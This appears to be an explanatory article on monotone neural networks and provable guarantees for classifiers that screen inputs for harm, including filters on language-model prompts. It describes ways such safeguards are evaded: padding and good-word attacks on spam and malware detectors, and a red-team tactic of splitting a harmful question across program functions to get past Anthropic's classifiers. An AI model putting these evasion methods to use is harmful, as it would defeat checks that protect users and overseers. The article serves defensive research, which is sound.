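# Monotone neural networks and provable guarantees for classifiers that screen inputs for harm

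## Screening classifiers, monotonicity and certificates

A monotone neural network is a neural network whose output never falls when certain of its inputs rise. Security researchers became interested in these networks because attackers can evade many detectors by padding a malicious program or message with innocent material until the detector's score drops, while leaving the harmful part unchanged. If added material can never lower the score, padding cannot work, and a short proof establishes this for every possible padding, including those nobody has tried. Similar detectors now screen requests to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and block those that seek help with, say, weapons. Their developers mostly judge them by how well they perform when people try to fool them. Whether monotonicity could provide proofs for these detectors too depends on what the proofs assume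 and how much accuracy the detectors would lose.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A screening classifier is a model that scores an input for harm and compares the score with a threshold. The system lets inputs below the threshold through and either blocks the rest or escalates them to a closer check. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences for language models, describes the usual arrangement, in which the classifier examines the user's prompt before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. If either is blocked, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the answer. Escalation saves money because only some inputs get the more expensive check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In one version, a small classifier scores all traffic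 and sends about a tenth to a larger, more expensive one. The small classifier can be set to flag inputs readily because its flags do not lead straight to a refusal.

A screening classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives a mild example of a false alarm, in which a filter that reacts to the word "bomb" may block a pupil who asks how not to bomb a test.

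Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For an earlier Anthropic system, the developers tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) while false alarms stayed under fixed limits. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one limit was half a percentage point of extra false alarms on a collection of real multi-turn chats. The finished system added refusals on 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues consider it progress that their successor system flags only 0.05% of production traffic.

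The rarer attacks are, the more a detector's usefulness depends on its false alarm rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a hypothetical computer site that logs a million events a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins, and a detector that catches all 20. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector also raises about 10 false alarms, so two in three alarms are real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 2% of alarms are real and the staff stop looking at them.

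A monitor's detection rate means little without the rate at which it flags harmless prompts of the same kind at the same threshold. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors attached to a language model's internal states with the model's own refusals. At equal false alarm rates, the monitors have no advantage. When the threshold was set on plainly worded harmless prompts and then applied to disguised ones, one monitor caught 72% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered under one kind of disguise and 79% under another. These figures alone don't show that the monitor is useful, because it may also flag many harmless disguised prompts at that threshold.

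Someone who sends a harmful prompt wants the filter to pass it, and gains nothing when the filter flags somebody else's harmless prompt. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, point to the same asymmetry in spam, malware, hate speech and financial fraud. It makes the defender's task easier than general robust classification, because the defender only has to show that an attack cannot turn a flag into a pass, not that it cannot change any decision.

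### Orders and monotone functions

"Never falls when the input rises" needs a definition of "rises", which a partial order provides. A partial order, written x ≤ x′ when x′ is above x, satisfies three conditions: every input is above itself; if x′ is above x and x″ is above x′, then x″ is above x; and no two different inputs are each above the other. Many pairs can be incomparable. For lists of feature values, the natural order puts x′ above x when no value in x′ is lower than the corresponding value in x. For texts, one candidate is the insertion order, which puts one text above another if inserting words into the second can produce the first. For example, "how to store chlorine safely at home" is above "how to store chlorine", but "how to store wine" is comparable with neither.

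*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) places program P′ above program P if the attacker can turn P into P′ with the available tools. Sometimes the attacker can also turn P′ back into P. The relation then fails the last clause of the definition and is only a preorder, but the argument that follows does not need that clause.

A function f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). Let f be the harm score and τ the threshold. Then:

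If f(x) ≥ τ and x ≤ x′, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ.

A monotone classifier that flags x therefore flags everything above x. Gimenez and colleagues use this implication as their definition of a robust detector. At a fixed threshold τ, it is slightly weaker than monotonicity, since the score may fall as long as it stays at or above τ. But operators recalibrate their thresholds, and a classifier that satisfies the implication at every threshold must be monotone, because setting τ = f(x) gives f(x′) ≥ f(x) for every x′ above x.

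For example, a toy filter might check whether a prompt names a toxin (x₁), asks for step-by-step instructions (x₂) and mentions a laboratory (x₃). Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + x₃, and the filter flags any prompt that scores 3 or more. If x′ is above x, the difference between their scores is the sum of each weight times the rise in its feature. No weight is negative and no feature falls, so the difference cannot be negative, and the filter is monotone. This argument would fail if the weight of the laboratory feature were −1 instead of 1.

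| Features present | Score with laboratory weight 1 | Score with laboratory weight −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin, instructions | 3.5: flagged | 3.5: flagged |
| Toxin, instructions, laboratory | 4.5: flagged | 2.5: passed |
| Toxin | 2: passed | 2: passed |
| Toxin, laboratory | 3: flagged | 1: passed |

With the negative weight, an attacker can lower the score of a request for a recipe from 3.5 to 2.5 by adding a sentence about a laboratory. The request then gets through, even though it still asks for the recipe. Spammers evade filters the same way, by adding words typical of legitimate mail.

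The last row of the table shows why a negative weight can be useful. When a technician asks the harmless question of how a laboratory should label a toxin, the filter with the negative weight lets it pass, while the monotone filter raises a false alarm. If most people who mention laboratories are technicians, ordinary training will learn that negative weight because it improves accuracy on ordinary traffic. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, explain that if the designer forbids negative weights, training pushes the weights of features that indicate harmlessness towards zero, and those features help only to set the threshold. The classifier then has less information to decide with, and they expect accuracy to drop on most problems. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces the usual drawback of monotonicity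 to the same restriction, since signs of harmlessness cannot count as evidence if no feature may lower the score.

Real classifiers also need a feature map, which turns the raw file or text into numbers, and the guarantee depends on it as much as on the classifier. Gimenez and colleagues prove that robustness follows if both are monotone. Everything the attacker does to the raw input must leave each feature value the same or higher, and the score must never fall when feature values rise. When attackers can only insert text, a count of alarming words meets the first condition, but the proportion of alarming words does not, because each innocent word added lowers it. A monotone classifier that uses proportions would therefore give no protection against padding.

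### Threat models, certificates and red-teaming

Every statement of this kind depends on a threat model, the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. Monotonicity fits an additive attacker, who can add features or content but cannot remove any. Fleshman and colleagues assume that their attacker can add absent features but cannot change those already present. They justify this on the practical grounds that adding is easy and effective, and they cite a survey in which nine out of ten studies on evading detectors of malicious PDF files used only additions. Herzog and colleagues make the same assumption for Android apps and treat removal and obfuscation as out of scope, though they acknowledge that attackers can do both.

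Within this threat model, the implication above holds however much the attacker adds and whatever the attacker knows, so an attacker with a full copy of the classifier's weights does no better than one who guesses. The assumption that attackers can only add content is harder to defend for prompts than for programs, because deleting parts of a malicious program tends to break it, whereas a request for instructions usually keeps its meaning when reworded.

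A certificate is a proof that a classifier's decision holds for every input in a stated set. In the most common kind, the set contains the inputs close to a given one, and the guarantee is local. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define local robustness as the label staying the same for all inputs within a distance ε of the given one. One way to prove it uses the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the toy filter's features could take any value between 0 and 1, and the size of a change is the total distance the features move. The Lipschitz constant is then 2, the size of the largest weight. A prompt that scores 3.5 is 0.5 above the threshold, so no change smaller than 0.25 can undo the detection. This certificate is correct even for the filter with the negative weight, but it does not protect against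 the attacker who adds a laboratory, because that is a change of size 1. Gimenez and colleagues criticise most certified defences for assuming small changes, since a malware author does not care how large a change is as long as the program still runs.

A global guarantee covers all inputs, as monotonicity does by constraining every pair of inputs in which one is above the other. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) argue that security needs such guarantees. Developers usually report local robustness as the share of test inputs for which a proof succeeds, but that share predicts what happens after deployment only if later inputs resemble the test set. Malware changes over time, and an attacker can choose an unusual starting point for which the local property fails.

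When a network's design does not guarantee a property, a developer can use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the trained model has the property or to find a counterexample. For the toy filter with the negative weight, the first two rows of the table are a counterexample to monotonicity. A verifier may also return "unknown". It is sound if its proofs are always right, and complete if it always reaches an answer. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a sound verifier may still reject a network that has the property. Completeness takes a lot of computation for general networks, but monotone networks are an exception for some questions because their lowest score over a range of inputs is at the bottom of the range.

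Even a sound proof applies to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. For example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 or 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to build networks that pass verification but misbehave on particular hardware or software. They sabotaged these networks themselves, so the result is mainly a warning for anyone who uses a network from an untrusted source.

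Developers of screening classifiers for language models have mostly relied on red-teaming, which means paying or asking people to break the system. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) object that red-teaming establishes "only the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". Cunningham and colleagues' results support this objection. Participants in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version of the Anthropic system, and nobody found one method that drew full answers to all the target questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then used automated tools and a lot of effort to find methods that worked across the target questions. The final version withstood its own campaign, and the total effort came to more than 1,700 hours. This is real evidence that the final version is hard to break, but it is not a proof. In verification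 terms, a search that approves a classifier whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, because it never rejects a safe classifier, but not sound, because it may approve an unsafe one.

Red-teaming, however, has the advantage that nobody has to specify in advance what attackers may do. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to put it back together. A certificate against additive attackers would not have covered that attack, and whoever designed it might not have thought to include the attack.

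### What monotonicity leaves open

A rule that flags every input is perfectly monotone, because its score is constant and so never falls. No attacker can get a harmful prompt past it, but it is useless because it also flags every harmless input. Pfrommer and colleagues describe how, as the threshold shifts towards flagging everything, the certified distance around each flagged input grows without limit and accuracy on harmless inputs goes to zero. A robustness guarantee is therefore meaningless without the accompanying false alarm rate. A rule that flags nothing is also monotone, but its guarantee is empty because there are no detections to preserve.

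Less extreme classifiers have a milder form of the same weakness. Monotonicity protects detections that the classifier has already made, but it doesn't help with harmful inputs that the classifier missed from the start. In the toy filter, a prompt that names a toxin and asks a single pointed question scores 2 and passes even without an attack. If a monotone filter misses 10% of the harmful prompts in a test set, it still misses at most 10% after an additive attacker has modified those same prompts. This is a strong guarantee against padding, but it doesn't cover harmful requests in forms that the test set did not contain. For example, the question scattered through the computer program may never have scored above the threshold.

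The word "monotone" is not very informative unless the reader also knows which order the guarantee refers to, exactly what was proved, and how much the guarantee increased false alarms and misses. The choice of order is fairly natural for programs and files, since attackers find it easier to add content than to remove it, but it is awkward for prose because a harmless text can contain an entire harmful one. For example, a news report that quotes a threat is above the threat in the insertion order, so a monotone classifier that flags the threat must also flag the report.

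## How a neural network is made monotone and how that is proved

The toy filter above has three weights, and their signs determine whether it is monotone. A neural network can have billions of weights, and it may be monotone even if some are negative. A developer can restrict the network so that training can only produce monotone functions, or train it freely and then prove that the result is monotone. Restricting the network this way makes the proof trivial but may rule out good classifiers. Proving monotonicity after training rules out fewer but takes far more computation.

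### Monotone by construction

A standard feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple function, the activation, to each resulting number. Suppose that no weight is negative and that the activation never falls when its input rises. If x rises, Wx + b cannot fall, so the layer's output cannot fall either. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the same argument applies at every layer and the final score cannot fall. The constants can have any sign because they do not multiply anything.

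A designer who wants monotonicity in only some features can leave the first-layer weights of the other features free. The weights of later layers must still be non-negative, because those layers combine signals from all the features. To keep weights non-negative during training, developers usually let the optimiser adjust unrestricted numbers and use the absolute values or squares of those numbers as the weights. The method is simple enough that security researchers could apply it to MalConv, an existing neural malware detector.

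If every activation is a ReLU, a network with non-negative weights can compute only convex functions, which excludes some monotone functions. ReLU, the most common activation, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A function is convex if, on the straight line between any two inputs, its value never rises above the line joining its values at those inputs. Its value at the midpoint is therefore at most the average of those two values. The function min(x₁, x₂) is monotone but not convex, because it is 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 1 at their midpoint, (1, 1).

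Suppose a screening classifier has two inputs, x₁, which measures how precisely a prompt identifies a toxin, and x₂, which measures how detailed the requested instructions are. A designer might want to flag prompts with a fair amount of both, such as (1, 1), and pass prompts with a lot of one and none of the other, such as (2, 0) and (0, 2). Flagging prompts when min(x₁, x₂) is at least 1 does this. A ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot, because if it scores (2, 0) and (0, 2) below the threshold, it must also score their midpoint, (1, 1), below the threshold.

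For a long time the usual remedy was an activation that levels off at both ends, such as the sigmoid. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) describe two disadvantages in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. Where the activation is almost flat, the optimiser gets almost no signal about how to change the weights, so training can stall. The network's output also has upper and lower limits, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the training data.

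They prove that activations need to level off at only one end, as long as the end alternates from layer to layer. ReLU is flat on the left. Its mirror image, −ReLU(−z), which equals min(z, 0), is flat on the right. To see why alternation helps, let both features lie between 0 and 1, choose a level t and a large number a, and consider

ReLU( min(a(x₁ − t), 0) + min(a(x₂ − t), 0) + 1 ).

If both features are at least t, both minima are 0 and the expression equals 1. If either feature is below t by more than 1/a, the expression equals 0. It therefore detects whether both features reach the level t. Averaging n such expressions over evenly spaced levels gives roughly the share of levels that both features reach. When a is at least n, this average is within 1/n of min(x₁, x₂). The network has no negative weights.

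Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers and an output layer are enough to match any monotone function on any finite set of inputs. In the proof, the first layer draws a boundary between each pair of inputs. The next two layers combine these boundaries so that, for each input, one unit detects which inputs should score at least as high. The output layer adds up the steps from each target value to the next, none of which is negative because the targets are in ascending order. Four layers are enough for any number of features, but the network may have to be very wide because the construction uses a boundary for every pair of inputs.

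The same result holds for ordinary ReLU activations if the sign of every weight is reversed. Two layers with non-positive weights reverse the order twice, so together they preserve it, and the ReLU between them acts as its own mirror image. Such networks are hard to start training, however. If the inputs are positive and the constants start at zero, the first layer outputs only zeros and the optimiser has nothing to work with. The layer that Sartor and colleagues recommend therefore accepts weights of both signs:

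W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where σ is the activation, W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. When x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, and the negative weight turns that fall into a rise. Training can then choose the sign of each weight, and with it the side on which the activation levels off.

Tests of the new layers used small tables of data. One was COMPAS, a set of Florida criminal records that researchers use to predict reoffending, where the score must not fall as any one of 4 features (out of 13) increases. The new layers reached 69.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for a plain network with non-negative weights and sigmoid activations. On a heart disease dataset with 2 monotone features out of 13, the new layers reached 94% and the plain network 89%. These results are good evidence that monotone networks can be trained well, but only weak evidence about screening. An attacker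 there may be able to raise almost any feature, so nearly all of them would have to be monotone.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, build the minimum into the network itself. Their Max-Monotone Network has several branches. One branch takes the largest input feature, and each of the others takes the largest of several weighted sums with non-negative weights. Each branch passes its result through a small monotone network, and the output is the minimum over all branches. To compute min(x₁, x₂), one branch can copy x₁ and another x₂, while the branch with the largest feature never affects the output. They prove that these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes as closely as desired on features between 0 and 1. They designed the network to prove that systems such as traffic networks stay out of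 dangerous states, so its value for classifying text is unknown.

These theorems show that monotone networks can represent non-convex functions. They do not help where harm does not rise with the features, as with the technician who mentions a laboratory. Non-negative weights are also not enough to make a transformer, the architecture behind language models, monotone. Its attention mechanism divides a fixed total of attention among the words, so giving more to one word leaves less for the others. For this reason, researchers who trained a language model with monotone parts restricted only its feed-forward layers.

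### Proving monotonicity after training

A network can be monotone even if it has negative weights, so the signs of the weights don't always show whether a network is monotone. An example is f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. This network has a negative weight on one path from x₁ to the output. But x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are never negative on this range, so the ReLUs change nothing and f equals 2x₂, which is monotone.

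*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to prove that a network is monotone. A function is monotone in a feature if its slope in that feature (the partial derivative) is never negative. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), each hidden unit adds aᵢwᵢₗ to the slope in feature l when it is active and nothing when it is inactive. The check represents this with a variable zᵢ that is 1 when unit i is active and 0 when it is inactive, and ties zᵢ to x with linear inequalities. A solver then finds the minimum of Σ aᵢwᵢₗzᵢ over all permitted inputs. This is a mixed-integer linear programme, because some variables must be whole numbers and others need not be, and good commercial solvers exist for such problems. If the minimum is zero or more for every feature that should be monotone, the network is proved monotone in those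 features.

In the example, the slope is z₁ − z₂ in x₁ and z₁ + z₂ in x₂. Both units are active on the whole range, so the slopes are 0 and 2 and the network passes. If x₂ could go as low as −2, the check would fail, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2 only the second unit is active and the slope in x₁ is −1. The proof therefore holds only for the stated range of inputs.

Simple tests can miss violations of monotonicity. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS and plotted how its score changed for one person as each monotone feature varied alone. Every curve rose as it should, but an optimiser found a combination of changes that broke monotonicity for the same person.

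They combine the check with training. A penalty discourages negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs, drawn afresh at each training step. If the trained network fails the check, they multiply the penalty's strength by ten and train again until it passes. They also had to build a small margin into the penalty, because without it the lowest slope always ended slightly below zero. (Chen and colleagues, in their work on spam-account classifiers, feed the counterexamples from a verifier back into training instead.)

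The check took under 4 seconds for 100 hidden units on a machine with 48 processor cores. But the time can grow exponentially with the number of units, and Liu and colleagues consider an exact answer impractical at around 1,000 integer variables. Solvers can stop early and return a lower bound on the true minimum, and a bound of zero or more is enough to prove monotonicity. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues divide the network into two-layer blocks and require each block to be monotone. This is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since a network can be monotone as a whole when its blocks are not.

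In one network that passed the check, about 43,000 of the 100,000 paths from monotone features to the output had a negative product of weights, so the freedom to use negative weights mattered in practice. On COMPAS, training first and proving monotonicity afterwards reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for a network of the same structure with non-negative weights. But in the later comparison by Sartor and colleagues, non-negative weights with sigmoid activations reached 69.3%, so much of that gap may have come from the activation function. On these small datasets, there is little sign that proving monotonicity after training gives higher accuracy than a well-designed monotone network can reach.

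### The lowest corner

Once a developer knows that a classifier is monotone, other properties of it become easy to prove. Suppose each feature can vary within a range, so that the possible inputs form a box. Because a monotone score never falls when a feature rises, it is lowest at the corner where every feature has its smallest value and highest at the opposite corner. To prove that the classifier flags everything in the box, the developer only has to run it once, on the lowest-scoring corner.

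If only some features are monotone, a verifier can fix those at their lowest values and search over the rest, which is a smaller problem. Alavi and colleagues apply the same principle to dynamical systems. They divide the possible states into boxes and check only corners, which let them certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables.

For ReLU networks in general, the question of whether a score can fall below a threshold somewhere in a box is NP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in every case. A cheap substitute is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network, layer by layer. Take the network

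g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂)

on the same box as before, with x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [0, 1]. The first ReLU's input lies in [0, 2] and the second's in [0, 1]. Adding these gives a score in [0, 3]. This is the exact range, since g is 0 at the lowest corner (1, 0) and 3 at the highest corner (2, 1). The agreement is no accident. When no weight is negative, the lower limit at each layer depends only on the lower limits before it, so computing it is the same as running the network on the lowest corner.

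Negative weights break this correspondence. For f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the two terms lie in [1, 3] and [0, 2], and subtracting the intervals gives [−1, 3]. The true range is [0, 2]. Reaching −1 would require x₁ = 1 in the first term and x₁ = 2 in the second, but interval arithmetic does not track that both terms share x₁. Since the slope check has already shown that f is monotone on this box, the corners give the exact range, from f(1, 0) = 0 to f(2, 1) = 2.

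### Verifying networks that may not be monotone

For other networks, verifiers improve on intervals by replacing the numeric bounds with two linear expressions in the original inputs, one guaranteed to lie below the score and the other above it. In f, the x₁ terms then cancel, since (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which gives the exact range [0, 2].

The difficulty comes from unstable units, whose input can be positive or negative within the box. If a unit's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, ReLU(z) bends at zero, so no single line describes it and a verifier encloses it between two lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the verifier may tune this slope to get the best result.

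A wider box shows how loose these bounds can be. Suppose x₁ ranges over [0, 2] instead, so that x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 2], and the developer wants to prove that f is never negative. Interval bounds prove only that f ≥ −2. Replacing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with its upper line, 2(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/3, raises the lower bound to −2/3, which is still too low to prove it.

Branch-and-bound closes such gaps by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, then f = 2x₂. If it is zero or less, then f = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative on this box, which proves that f is never negative there, something the single calculation could not prove. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. It can also split the range of an input, which works well when there are few inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that splitting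 a unit may not tighten the limits by itself, because basic bound propagation treats units separately and ignores the condition that defines the case. The verifier α,β-CROWN solves this by adding the condition to the calculation with a multiplier, which it tunes together with the slopes.

A network with k unstable units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) reduce this number in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* by reusing finished cases. If a verifier has proved the property for every input that leaves units 1 and 3 inactive, it can rule out that combination in all remaining cases. Their method handled networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small images. These networks were too large for earlier methods that obtained similar constraints from mixed-integer solvers.

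Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, divided the work between two graphics processors. For a network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights, this halved the peak memory per processor from 27 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, the same approach changed the output bounds because it replaced some linear bounds with intervals. The output bounds moved by up to about 6 in networks with four layers and by almost 800 in one with six. Another way of dividing the work left the bounds unchanged and allowed a complete proof for an image classifier on CIFAR-100, but saved less peak memory. When the verifier splits the problem into cases, the tunable slopes take up more memory than the network's weights.

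An annual competition compares these tools. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition, which compared 13 tools. Each benchmark in that edition could take at most six hours in total, or 3.6 minutes per question if it had 100 questions, and most tools ran on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN accepts transformers, and the benchmarks included one for vision transformers, but a tool that accepts an architecture can't necessarily verify it at every size. The networks that Zhou and colleagues call very large classify small images, and a large language model is much bigger and deeper.

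Rounding complicates even a successful proof. Before 2026, verification competitions accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly, and only an exact violation of the property can overturn another tool's proof. Rounding is less of a problem for networks that are monotone by construction. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so a ReLU network with non-negative weights stays monotone after rounding, as long as it always performs its additions in the same order.

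### Small changes in any direction

Monotonicity doesn't limit how far the score can drop when a feature falls, so an attacker who rewords a prompt to lower one feature slightly may lower the score by any amount. Two other designs limit how much the score can change when features change slightly in any direction.

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network h whose slope in each feature always lies between −λ and λ, and add a linear term:

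f(x) = h(x) + λ(x₁ + … + xₙ).

The added term raises every slope by λ, so the slopes of f lie between 0 and 2λ. f is therefore monotone and has a known Lipschitz constant. The toy filter with the negative laboratory weight, 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ − x₃, has slopes within [−2, 2]. Adding 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) turns it into 4x₁ + 3.5x₂ + x₃, in which mentioning a laboratory counts slightly towards harm instead of against it. If f should be monotone in only some features, the sum includes only those.

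This design covers an attacker who raises some features and lowers others. Suppose a flagged input scores m above the threshold and every feature is monotone. Lowering features by a total of d lowers the score by at most 2λd, and raising other features cannot lower it further. The input therefore stays flagged after any increases combined with reductions that total less than m/(2λ). With a threshold of 6, the modified toy filter gives a prompt with a toxin and instructions a score of 7.5, so the prompt is guaranteed to stay flagged if its features fall by a total of less than 0.375. This guarantee is useful for graded features, but it does not cover a rewording that removes a feature completely, which is a change of size 1.

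The limit must apply to each feature separately. If the network instead limited the length of the vector of slopes to λ, the score could not be nearly flat in two features at once after λ was added to each slope. The network must also be able to reach the slope limit, because a feature with no effect on f needs a slope of exactly −λ in h. ReLU networks with such limits have difficulty doing this because ReLU outputs zero for every negative input. Nolte and colleagues use an activation that sorts numbers within small groups, which passes slopes on without shrinking them, and the resulting networks can approximate every monotone function with the chosen Lipschitz constant. A particle physics experiment at CERN has used the design to decide in real time which collisions to record. In the comparison by Sartor and colleagues, the design reached 69.3% on COMPAS and 90% on the heart disease data,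 close to the other monotone networks.

The other design uses convexity, which was a drawback earlier, to produce certificates. Pfrommer and colleagues build feature-convex networks, in which a feature map φ with a known Lipschitz constant L feeds a convex network g. The weights of g that act on the outputs of earlier layers must be non-negative, but those that act directly on the features can have any sign. The score therefore need not be monotone, and evidence of harmlessness can lower it.

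Measure the score so that the threshold is at zero, and let x be a flagged input, with g(φ(x)) > 0. A convex function never goes below any of its tangents. If the attacker changes x by δ, then

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g(φ(x)) · (φ(x + δ) − φ(x)),

where ∇g is the list of slopes of g. The last term can be negative, but its size is at most the size of the slopes times the distance that the features move, and the features move at most L times the size of δ. The new score therefore stays positive as long as

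‖δ‖ < r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (L · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖\*).

The asterisk means that slopes must be measured in a way that matches how changes are measured. If the size of δ is the total change over all features, the relevant slope is the largest single one. For instance, the convex network g from the interval example scores 3 at (2, 1), where its slopes are 1 and 2. With a threshold of 1, the margin is 2, so the radius is 2/2 = 1. This radius is exact, because lowering x₂ by 1 brings the score down to the threshold.

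The certificate covers only the sensitive class, the inputs that the classifier flags. A tangent gives a lower bound on a convex score but no upper bound, so it cannot certify that a harmless input will still pass after a change. This limitation does not matter for screening, because the attacker wants detections to fail. Computing the certificate takes only one run of the network and one calculation of its slopes.

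Pfrommer and colleagues compared the design with other methods on several two-class problems, including cat and dog photographs and malware files shown as images. They used thresholds that gave both classes the same accuracy. One alternative, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input, and its certificates hold only with high probability. Another uses Cayley layers, which have a built-in Lipschitz limit.

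| Method | Malware: accuracy | Malware: seconds per input | Cats and dogs: accuracy | Cats and dogs: seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 97.9% | 0.003 | 68.0% | 0.002 |
| Randomised smoothing (Gaussian noise) | 98.0% | 112 | 65.0% | 5.8 |
| α,β-CROWN | 97.7% | 6.1 | 61.6% | 9.1 |
| Cayley layers | not run | not run | 76.1% | 0.04 |

On the malware images, the feature-convex network matched the others in accuracy, and its certified radii for total change were about a hundred times larger than those from smoothing. The task was to pick out one malware family from a collection of malware, not to tell malware from legitimate programs. The network was 97.9% accurate on each class, so its false alarm rate was about 2%, which is high for a filter that screens all traffic. Telling cats from dogs was much harder. Without its feature map, the network classified only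 73.4% of its own training images correctly, although a convex network that gets all of them right has been proved to exist. Pfrommer and colleagues leave finding such a network as an open problem.

For the malware files, a radius of r means an attacker can change any r bytes to any values without evading detection. Pfrommer and colleagues warn that this certificate is mainly an illustration, since reordering unrelated instructions changes many bytes without changing what the program does. Inserting one byte near the start of a file also changes many bytes, because it shifts every later byte by one position. The certificate therefore gives little protection against insertions, the attacks monotone detectors handle best.

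## Malware and spam filters with non-negative weights

Insertions also defeated early spam filters. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek demonstrated the spammers' trick of adding innocent words, which they called the good-word attack. They thought only regular retraining would stop it. Herzog and colleagues list later attacks of the same kind, including one on Google Chrome's phishing filter. In another case, inserted content reduced a PDF detector's scores for malicious files from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

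In 2018, Fleshman and colleagues tested whether non-negative weights would stop such attacks. They trained two malware detectors and two spam filters, each with and without the constraint, and attacked both versions. The attacker could only add features, but knew the model, its weights and its training data. The limit to adding features excludes packing, in which malware authors compress or encrypt a program to hide its contents. Fleshman and colleagues leave packed programs to tools that run a program and monitor its behavior.

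### The detectors and the attacks

The first detector was MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) presented in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. They designed it to classify Windows programs from their raw bytes, without experts choosing the features. MalConv converts each byte into eight learned numbers, a step called embedding, and divides the file into windows of 500 bytes. It applies 128 pattern-detecting filters to each window and keeps only each filter's highest value across the whole file, which is called max-pooling. The final layers turn these 128 maxima into a probability that the file is malicious. Max-pooling suits Windows programs because their parts can come in almost any order.

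The second detector was much simpler. It recorded which six-byte sequences (n-grams) occurred in a file. Like the toy filter, it then added up their weights and compared the sum with a threshold. Of the million most frequent sequences in two million training files, ordinary training gave about 67,000 a nonzero weight. The two spam filters worked the same way with the 10,000 most common words. Fleshman and colleagues trained one on 37,822 emails from the 2006 edition of TREC, a series of public tests for text search and filtering, and the other on 75,419 emails from the 2007 edition. About two-thirds of the emails in each set were spam.

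Fleshman and colleagues attacked MalConv by adding an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious files and using the network's own gradients to fill it with bytes chosen to make the file look harmless. The attack succeeded on 95.4% of the files with the ordinary network, but on only 0.6% with the non-negative one. The ordinary network is weaker than the 95.4% suggests. The attack failed on the remaining files because the network had given them a probability that rounded to exactly 1, which left no gradient to follow, and a more persistent attacker could have got round this.

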